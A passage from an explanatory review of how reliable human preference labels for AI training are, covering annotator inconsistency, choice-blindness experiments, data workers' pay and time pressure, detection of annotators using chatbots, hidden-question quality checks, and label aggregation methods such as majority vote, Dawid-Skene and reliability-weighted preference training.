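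| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

The same person could reasonably find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Scoring a routine greeting 10 and later 100 is much harder to justify.

### Whether the similar pairs were equivalent

The headline percentages overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because people rating similar prompts were not always rating the same answer. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, and one may have been better.

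An appendix to the paper gives a much higher PRISM figure, 54.9%, for a wider pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. PRISM showed up to four answers to each opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations would yield about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt and different answers. If the wider pool consists largely of such pairs, the 54.9% mostly reflects people telling good answers from bad ones, as they were asked to do.

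The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. Its 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful. In one pair, for example, the first prompt was about how a school records grades and the second was about what personal details it keeps about pupils. Judging by their counts, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the person had rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a careful person should.

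The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner result. In about 29% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 15 points, and in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the pair about reactors and 22% for the pair about software security. People may rely more on wording when they know little about the subject. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how common the effect is in other data.

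The four types rest on even less evidence. There were only 44 cases, and the researchers selected them for inconsistency, so they do not show how often people scored repeated answers consistently. The researchers also could not observe what anyone was thinking. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores. The finding that generic messages produce non-attitudes is therefore largely a result of how the researchers sorted the cases.

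PRISM's design allows other explanations for some of the 44 cases. Participants saw several answers at once, so the same greeting could score 100 beside three poor answers and 50 beside a better one. After the opening turn, both answers came from the same model, and for a short message they could have been identical. A participant who saw two identical answers might have scored only one of them carefully. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring on a slider adds some noise to each person's ratings, but imprecise use of the slider would not explain a swing from 10 to 100.

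### Consistency and harsher harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes results in one direction, which would make it a systematic label error. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of prompts were drawn at random from all those the person rated

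A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

Despite its name, the ratio measures how widely a person's scores spread across different prompts on one theme, not whether anyone answered the same question differently. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator's scores should vary. Suppose five privacy prompts are steadily more harmful. Someone who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may have a ratio near 1, while someone who scores all five 100 has a ratio of 0 and counts as more consistent, although only the first person has distinguished between the prompts.

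The link between consistency and harsher ratings could arise partly because a person who rates everything at the maximum is perfectly consistent on any repeat test. The ratio partly corrects for this by dividing by the person's overall variance, and it is undefined for someone whose ratings never vary. But an annotator who gives 100 to nearly everything except a few harmless prompts will still have a low ratio in most themes and a high average. The data do not show that the stricter half judged harm more accurately.

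Removing inconsistent annotators also changed fewer majority labels than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, removing the less consistent half of annotators changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half changed 11. The reported figure of 18.6% appears to add the two results together.

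Some of those 17 would probably have changed anyway, because Li and colleagues designed about two-thirds of the prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where five votes can easily go either way. The published analysis doesn't compare the result with the removal of a random half of the annotators, which would show how many of the changes are due to inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items sensibly, and because they varied with wording and content. The PluriHarms data support the first point. Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed any of three checks, and the remaining 100 gave plainly harmful prompts an average of 92 and plainly harmless ones 7. This rules out people who clicked at random throughout, but not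 lapses in attention during a session that typically took over an hour. It also does not cover the "Hello" scores, which come from the other dataset.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves a trained model. They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so a company would have to measure consistency during the work instead of screening people in advance. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost.

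Twenty repeats per person are enough to identify someone who answers at random on a scale with many points, but not to rank ordinary annotators. If a person's true consistency on a two-way choice is 75%, sampling error alone could put the measured rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. All 16 crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment fell within that range. Twenty repeats from each of 50 annotators would give their average consistency to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough to compare two sets of instructions.

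### Failing to notice a swapped choice

People can also fail to notice when a choice they have just made is switched. In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs, and asked participants to explain their choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

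In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked the participant to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then swapped in a rival answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

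The written explanations suggest that fewer people were fooled. In 21% of the swaps, the participant gave reasons that matched the swapped answer. In 34.5%, the reasons still described the answer they had first chosen, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. AI models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking. Nine people who had reported nothing during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and a swap between two equally good answers is easy to miss.

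The experiment shows that people monitor their own choices poorly, at least when they can't see the alternative. It does not show that 91% of ordinary preference labels are wrong, or even unstable. An ordinary labelling tool records the choice when the annotator clicks, before any swap could happen, and Wu never asked participants to repeat a comparison. Professional tools also often keep both answers on the screen, which should make a swap easier to notice.

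The result matters more for checks that rely on an annotator's memory. If a software fault reversed the shop's labels, asking annotators to confirm or explain their recorded choices would probably miss most of the errors. Showing them both answers again, without the recorded choice, would be a better check.

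## Working conditions, instructions and quality checks

Some of the inconsistency in human labels comes from how the work is set up. An annotator who knows a shop's refund rule can still mislabel a reply about it because the guide is vague, the timer is about to run out or the screen has no button for two equally good answers. Employers test annotators to catch such errors, but annotators can learn to pass many of the tests without doing better work.

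### Evidence from workers and employers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), describes data work in the United States in detail. Between April and July 2025, 160 data workers answered a survey, and 15 of them also gave interviews. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid. AWU-CWA is a union that organises these workers, and TechEquity campaigns for better contracting standards. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have reached unhappy workers more easily than contented ones. The survey did not test the workers' labels, so it provides only indirect evidence about label accuracy.

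GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, was one of the main employers in the survey, and the union was already in open dispute with it. One rater told Fortune (2025) that the company introduced a new policy on staff "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic workers published a letter in April 2025 demanding fairer pay and more job security. The company declined to comment to the magazine.

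In October 2026, the Turkish news site bianet reported complaints from a better-paid expert, a communications specialist identified as Victoria, who worked for an AI laboratory through a recruitment platform. Victoria said the client sharply cut the time allowed per task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over and tripled the number of workers. Victoria's paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours over the final two weeks. This is one anonymous account, but it closely matches what the lower-paid workers described.

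### Instructions, time and pay

Half of the respondents to the union's survey found the requirements for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers they saw.

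Unclear cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement among the HealthBench physicians, a smaller effect than that guess suggests. Changes to the instructions can cause a different problem, even when annotators follow the rules. Suppose the shop allows goodwill refunds in March and bans them in April. If 80% of the March labels favour the refund and 80% of the April labels favour the warranty, combining equal numbers of labels from each month makes the two answers look equally good.

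Some developers deliberately leave the rating criteria undefined. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. This can capture a range of views, but when two workers disagree, the developer cannot later tell whether they judged the answer differently or understood the term differently.

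Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, another supplier, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Watching 3% of a video is not enough to reliably report that the rest breaks no rules. About a third of the surveyed workers with time limits skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of the limits, so the hardest items may also end up with fewer labels.

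Annotators paid by the task, or for a fixed number of minutes per task, earn less per hour when they take extra time to be careful. The Telus worker said that someone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task received pay for five. At $14 an hour, a typical wage at Telus, that is $1.17 for ten minutes' work, or $7 an hour. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, said some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. These accounts show that annotators have an incentive to hurry. To measure how much this incentive harms the labels, an employer would have to give similar annotators the same items under different pay rules.

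### Subject knowledge and forced choices

Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. This gives people a reason to accept any task that appears, including ones they do not understand. According to the union's report, 87% of workers regularly receive tasks without adequate training, but this includes those who receive them about once a month. For 46%, it happens several times a week or more. According to the same report, Google used to encourage raters to skip material that needed expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

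Knowledge affects measured results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on preparing data for reward models, people working alone scored 81% and 76% on two measures, compared with 87% and 77% for people working with AI tools. The paper links the difference mainly to tasks with checkable answers, and reports that people without the relevant expertise could not easily tell which answer was better in some pairs. The comparison does not isolate knowledge, because the tools also save effort, but clearer instructions alone are unlikely to make a confident guess about code accurate.

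In other pairs, neither answer is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes that preference datasets rarely let annotators mark two answers as equally good, because that label seems uninformative. Yet Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, examined four public preference datasets and found that in three of them most pairs had no clear winner.

Requiring annotators to choose between equally good answers can make bad data look reliable. Suppose 30% of pairs are true ties and two annotators agree on 90% of the rest. If they settle ties by tossing a coin, they agree on 78% of all pairs, and the tosses add random noise. If they both pick the longer answer, agreement rises to 93%, and the reward model learns to favor length. A "no difference" button would let annotators record ties instead, although those in a hurry could also use it to avoid reading.

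### Annotators who use AI

Annotators who lack time or knowledge can ask a chatbot, sometimes at their employer's suggestion. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member quoted in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, said managers told raters to ask Google's Gemini when they did not know something, so that they would finish in five minutes instead of researching for an hour.

Other employers dismiss people for using AI. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media in September on contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Some projects had more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. Two of the three OpenAI contractors interviewed said that employers had removed people for using AI, and one said that among thousands of workers "there are tons that have been caught". One contractor admitted using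 AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Contractors who review other people's work may not use AI, including Grammarly or machine translation, or AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the document calls unreliable. To spot AI use, they look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell the annotator what raised their suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide, but this also makes it hard for a wrongly accused annotator to respond.

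Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Mercor sells human expertise, so it has an interest in appearing strict. A spokeswoman had already acknowledged in January that some contractors had used AI to critique AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the 404 Media article, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

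A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. Random choices add noise to the labels, and deliberately wrong choices cancel out correct ones. One person doing either has little effect on a large project. If one annotator in a hundred reversed every choice, an answer that should win 73% of comparisons would still win about 72.5%.

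Secret AI use is potentially more harmful because many annotators may consult the same few models. Developers can reasonably use AI labels if they know which labels came from AI and can compare them with human judgements, but hidden AI labels contaminate the human judgements needed for that comparison. They can also make annotators appear to agree more than they do. If three annotators paste the same pair into the same chatbot, they will probably submit the same answer, and the developer will count it as three separate human judgements.

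AI answers to survey questions can differ from people's. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in the United States to answer questions about privacy and drones. Suspected AI answers were more alike than the others, and requests to delete personal data appeared in about 11% of them, compared with 30% of the rest. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with only one of the other participants.

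### How common AI use is

Estimates of how many survey participants use AI vary widely between recruitment sites. In data collected in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected AI use when someone copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text into every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each figure comes from about 50 people, so the true Prolific rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. Some of those flagged may have written their own answers in another program and pasted them in.

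For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. More experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed them, which suggests that newer researchers may miss cases. These figures do not show what share of the answers were AI-written.

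These figures all concern written answers and do not transfer easily to preference labels. When an annotator only clicks A or B, AI use is harder to detect because there is no prose to examine. Using AI also saves less time, since a dishonest annotator can click at random faster than a chatbot can process both answers.

OpenAI's reviewers and 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers used speed as a warning sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, participants suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for other participants, although the difference was not statistically significant. A rule that flags only fast workers would miss many suspected AI users.

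Simple measures to prevent AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none of 50 for using it, compared with four of 50 without the request, a difference that could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use, but at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use it, and 29.4% avoided the work in another way, by giving unrelated or one-word answers.

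### Screening and hidden questions

Most employers start with a qualification test. It can exclude people who lack the language or subject knowledge, but candidates may take more care on the test than they do later, near the end of a long batch. They can also get help from a chatbot or pass answers to each other. A good work record is no more reliable as a filter. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms, and Mechanical Turk still had ten times as many suspected AI users as the other. Testing also burdens honest workers, since 53% of the union's respondents said they received no pay for it.

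Some companies screen applicants by video. According to bianet, AI interviewers assess pacing, enunciation and filler words as well as the content of answers. Applicants can rehearse smooth speech, and it has no obvious connection with the ability to notice errors in a reply, such as a wrong refund period.

Once annotators are at work, employers can mix in hidden questions with known answers. These catch people who click at random, misunderstand a clear rule or stop paying attention. The number of questions matters more than employers may expect. Suppose the shop wants to keep annotators who are right 90% of the time and remove those who are right 70% of the time. The chance of getting at least k of n questions right follows the binomial distribution, which adds up the probabilities of k, k + 1 and so on up to n correct answers:

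P(at least k correct) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

p is the annotator's accuracy, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are correct. The table uses the pass mark that minimizes the sum of the two error rates.

| Hidden questions | Pass mark | 90%-accurate annotators who fail | 70%-accurate annotators who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
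| 40 | 33 | 4% | 6% |

About 40 hidden questions are therefore enough to keep both errors near 5%. If one item in twenty is a hidden question, an annotator has to label 800 items to answer all 40. At five minutes each, that takes 67 hours, or more than two weeks at the median hours in the union's survey. By then the shop has collected hundreds of labels from every weak annotator.

When weak annotators are rare, some of the people who fail even this test will be good annotators. If ten of 100 annotators are only 70% accurate, the 40-question test would fail about nine of those ten and four of the 90 good ones. Anyone who fails should therefore get a closer review before being dismissed.

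Annotators can get past hidden questions by recognising them and sharing the answers, and chatbots often answer them correctly. The leading chatbots all passed the reading question in Xu and Malkin's survey. Yet only 67% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of other participants, perhaps because the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Hidden questions still catch careless people, but they are little help in detecting anyone who lets a chatbot do everything.

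### Checks when no answer is known

Hidden questions need clear answers, and many comparisons have none. An expert can label some of an annotator's pairs again, but then two honest people may disagree. Liu and colleagues model this by supposing that an annotator judges carefully on a share η of pairs and guesses on the rest. If a proportion p of people like the annotator, and a proportion q of people like the expert, would choose answer A, then

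probability of agreement = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

When 95% of annotators and 95% of experts prefer option A, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 82.4% of the time. Telling the two annotators apart, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, would take about 190 checked pairs. When only 60% prefer A, the agreement rates are 52% and 51.6%, and the same test would take about 170,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues calculate that, in the three datasets with many close calls, even a checker who knew the true preference probabilities would need roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator. They note that a company that can afford that many expert checks could hire the experts to do the labelling.

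They recommend repeated items instead, because an annotator with an unusual but steady opinion will agree with themselves. In their model, careful annotators give the same label twice with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ reflects how often they waver. With δ at 0.1, about 110 repeats would be enough to tell a careful annotator from a careless one. But when Abercrombie and colleagues tested crowdworkers on difficult texts, the workers repeated only 74% of their labels. If all of them were careful, δ was about 0.52 and the test would need more than 900 repeats. The model also assumes that careless annotators guess, so the test would miss someone who always picks the longer answer, since their labels would be perfectly consistent.

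Assigning the same item to several people can reveal an annotator who labels by habit, provided the others have different habits. It can also flag an annotator who was the only one to notice an error. Annotators who know that employers compare their labels have a reason to guess what the majority will say, or to coordinate. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

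In a calibration meeting, annotators label the same items separately, discuss where they differ and clarify the guide. This is a good way to find people who have misread a criterion, which repeated items cannot do. But people may give way to the most senior person in the room. Agreement reached through discussion is also not evidence of reliability, so the figure to report is the agreement measured beforehand. When Xu and Malkin sorted survey answers by theme, their independent agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After discussion it was 100%, because they had settled every difference.

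Review by a second person can catch factual errors and failures to follow instructions that statistical checks miss, but only if the reviewer knows enough about the subject. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down, and that managers would rather the worker raise their average score by doing more tasks than hear an appeal. A reviewer who sees the first label may also accept it without checking, so having a second person label the item without seeing the first label is a stronger test.

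### Pay tied to quality

Bonuses for good work counter the incentive to hurry, but they depend on the same imperfect checks. Liu and colleagues compare a contract that pays a fixed bonus to annotators who reach a pass mark with one that raises pay steadily with the score. For each, they measure how far the company falls short of the result it could achieve if it could observe quality directly. With n checked items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the sliding scale and 1/√(n log n) for the pass mark. Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with the sliding scale and to just under half with the pass mark.

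Under a sliding scale, an annotator who is already safely above the pass mark still gains from taking more care. The result assumes that people can vary their effort by small degrees. If they can choose only from a few levels, such as careful and careless, earlier theory favours the pass mark. These are mathematical results about annotators who weigh money against effort, and no paid annotators worked under either contract to test them.

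When the test is short, good workers will also sometimes miss the pass mark. If the shop ran the 20-question test every week, 43% of its 90%-accurate annotators would fail at least once in four weeks. Employers had suspended 31% of the workers in the union's survey, usually without pay, and several said they never learned why. Workers who could lose a bonus or their job have good reason to study what the test rewards, whether or not that makes their labels better.

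## Combining labels that conflict

When annotators label the same item differently, a developer usually still needs one label to train on. The simplest rule is majority vote, which takes the label that most annotators gave. It works well when annotators are usually right and make different mistakes.

### Majority vote and shared errors

Suppose three annotators check whether the shop assistant's replies state the refund rule correctly. Each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

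0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84

Three annotators who are each 75% accurate therefore produce labels that are 84% accurate. Five would reach 90% and nine would reach 95%.

Taking the majority vote of three annotators doesn't improve accuracy if they all make the same mistakes. When all three go wrong on the same quarter of the replies, the majority is right 75% of the time, and the money spent on the two extra labels is wasted. In a milder case, all three misjudge the fifth of replies that contain a long, warm apology and are right about 94% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still 75% accurate overall, and their majority vote is 79% accurate. Adding more annotators like them could not raise that above 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical voter is more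 likely to be wrong than right.

Even a weak correlation between mistakes limits what extra annotators add. If γ is the correlation between two annotators' errors, n annotators are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ at 0.1, a thousand annotators are worth about ten. Kohli's estimate that nine AI judges were worth about two comes from this formula, which gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. On one dataset the nine models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, when independent votes should have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%.

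Majority vote also ignores differences in skill. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 82% of the time. Using the first annotator's labels alone would be more accurate, but the team collecting the labels usually doesn't know which annotator that is.

### The Dawid-Skene method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers. Crowdsourcing projects later adopted the method. For example, *DAiSEE* (2016) used it to combine labels of how engaged people looked in video clips. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses Dawid and Skene's original data, in which five anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients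 before surgery.

1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. For each annotator, count how often they gave each label when the guess was "harmful" and when it was "safe". These rates form the annotator's error table.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate how probable each true label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing much.

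In the third step, each possible true label for an item gets a score. The score is the share of items with that true label, multiplied, for each annotator, by how often they give such items the label they gave this one. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the probability that the label is the true one.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl label 20 replies. Ana and Ben are careful, but Carl marks nearly everything "safe" to finish sooner.

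| Ana | Ben | Carl | Replies | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | harmful | 1 | harmful |
| harmful | harmful | safe | 6 | harmful |
| harmful | safe | harmful | 1 | harmful |
| safe | harmful | harmful | 1 | harmful |
| harmful | safe | safe | 1 | safe |
| safe | harmful | safe | 1 | safe |
| safe | safe | safe | 9 | safe |

The majority labels 9 replies harmful and 11 safe. Against those labels, Ana and Ben each catch 8 of the 9 harmful replies and wrongly flag 1 of the 11 safe ones. Carl catches only 3 of the harmful replies and flags none of the safe ones.

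Now take the reply that only Ana flagged. If it is harmful, Ana was right, and Ben and Carl both missed it:

9/20 × 8/9 × 1/9 × 6/9 = 0.030

If it is safe, Ana was wrong and the other two were right:

11/20 × 1/11 × 10/11 × 11/11 = 0.045

The probability that the reply is harmful is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.045), or about 39%. The majority had treated it as safe. Carl's vote now has little weight because he calls most harmful replies safe too. A second round raises the probability to 56%, which reverses the majority label, and after five rounds it is 83%.

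Twenty replies are too few to give much confidence in that result. Pullin and colleagues note that the standard calculation often produces error rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which are implausible for real people. Carl's estimated 0% rate of wrongly flagging replies is one example. Their version starts from a weak assumption that annotators are right about 60% of the time, which keeps small samples from producing such extremes.

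### When the majority is biased

The method assumes that every item has one true label and that an annotator's chance of error depends only on that label, so it treats subtle and obvious errors as equally easy to spot. It also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is known, which is why *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) classes it as a "naive Bayes" model. According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), the method can lose accuracy when its assumptions are violated, whereas majority vote is robust to such violations.

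Repeatedly weighting annotators by their agreement with the combined labels can give the most accurate annotator the least weight if the others share a bias. Suppose three people compare 100 pairs of replies. In 30 pairs, one reply is a warm apology with the wrong refund rule, and two of the annotators always choose it. The third looks up the rule and chooses the correct reply. All three choose correctly in the other 70 pairs. Measured against the majority labels, the two biased annotators appear 100% accurate and the careful one 70% accurate, when the reverse is true. Further rounds of weighting don't correct this, because the biased annotators now have perfect scores and outvote the third in every dispute.

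The shop needs outside evidence to discover the mistake, such as hidden questions or an expert who checks a sample of disputed pairs. Weighting alone does little. When Kohli applied the Dawid-Skene method and accuracy-based weights to the nine AI judges, the methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would have achieved, even when given the correct answers.

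### Reliability weights in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues brought this approach to preference training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026). They object that standard methods treat a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. Their method estimates an error table for each annotator, covering three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. An annotator's reliability is the estimated chance of giving the right label, averaged over the three labels.

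The estimates affect training in two ways. The method drops pairs whose most probable true label is a tie, and it weights the remaining pairs by how strongly reliable annotators agree. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for A, leaving out ties, then

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

H measures how evenly the votes split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, and λ sets how steeply. With λ at 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, so a contested pair still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

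Huang and colleagues trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons. They combined their method with three ways of training on preferences, including direct preference optimization, for 12 experiments in all. They mainly measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, after adjusting for length.

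This win rate rose in all 12 experiments, by a median of about 2.4 percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, it rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. The largest gain, from 28.6% to 40.3%, was for a model that ordinary training had made slightly worse. On a second benchmark, with harder questions, scores rose in 10 experiments and fell slightly in 2.

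Most of the improvement came from the new labels rather than the weights. In the experiment with the 38.3% win rate, using the new labels without the weights gave 37.5%. Using the weights with ordinary labels gave 35.8%, almost the same as using neither. With the new labels, 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs were ties, up from 12% in both datasets, so part of the benefit may come simply from removing close calls. Removing the pairs that annotators had been least confident about helped less, with a win rate of 36.1%, but Huang and colleagues did not report removing the same number of pairs as their method does.

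The HelpSteer2 results also cast doubt on whether knowing which annotators are reliable explains all of the gain. That dataset does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as one person, and scores still improved. MultiPref does identify its annotators, but the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

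### The case against a single true label

Human label variation is disagreement that comes from real differences between people or from items that can be read in more than one way. If much of the disagreement in preference data is of this kind, the Dawid-Skene method rests on a false premise. Someone from a minority culture who judges every reply carefully by that culture's standards will often disagree with the majority. The method will treat these disagreements as errors and give that person less influence over every item, including items on which they know more than anyone else. Majority vote at least counts each person equally, whereas reliability weighting gives people less influence the more consistently they hold a minority view.

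Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which Huang and colleagues later used too. Annotators had conflicting preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or at most a slight difference. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and looked for causes of the disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

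| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word one. An annotator who prefers the shorter answer has not made a mistake, and collecting more labels will not establish which answer is truly better.

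Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary of the labels and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. The effect on training is the same, however, because the summary still determines which labels count as errors.

Zhang and colleagues inferred their figures for the causes of disagreement from the annotators' answers, without asking the annotators for their reasons. People also often contradict their own earlier labels, so an apparent difference in taste may disappear two weeks later. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that disagreement is mostly carelessness, but it does not show how much of it reflects settled preferences.

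### Keeping the distribution of labels

A developer can preserve disagreement by training on every label instead of only the majority label. If three of five annotators prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on a single label for A instead treats A as always preferred and pushes the difference as high as training allows.

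That lead of 0.41 could still mean that everyone finds A slightly better, or that 60% love it and 40% hate it. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict both an average score for each answer and how widely people's scores vary. They tested how well each model distinguished sharply contested pairs from pairs on which annotators agreed, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, even when trained on every label. The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual preferences about as well as the ordinary ones. They are still far from reliable at detecting disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs from training or handling them separately, which is close to what Huang and colleagues do when they drop likely ties.

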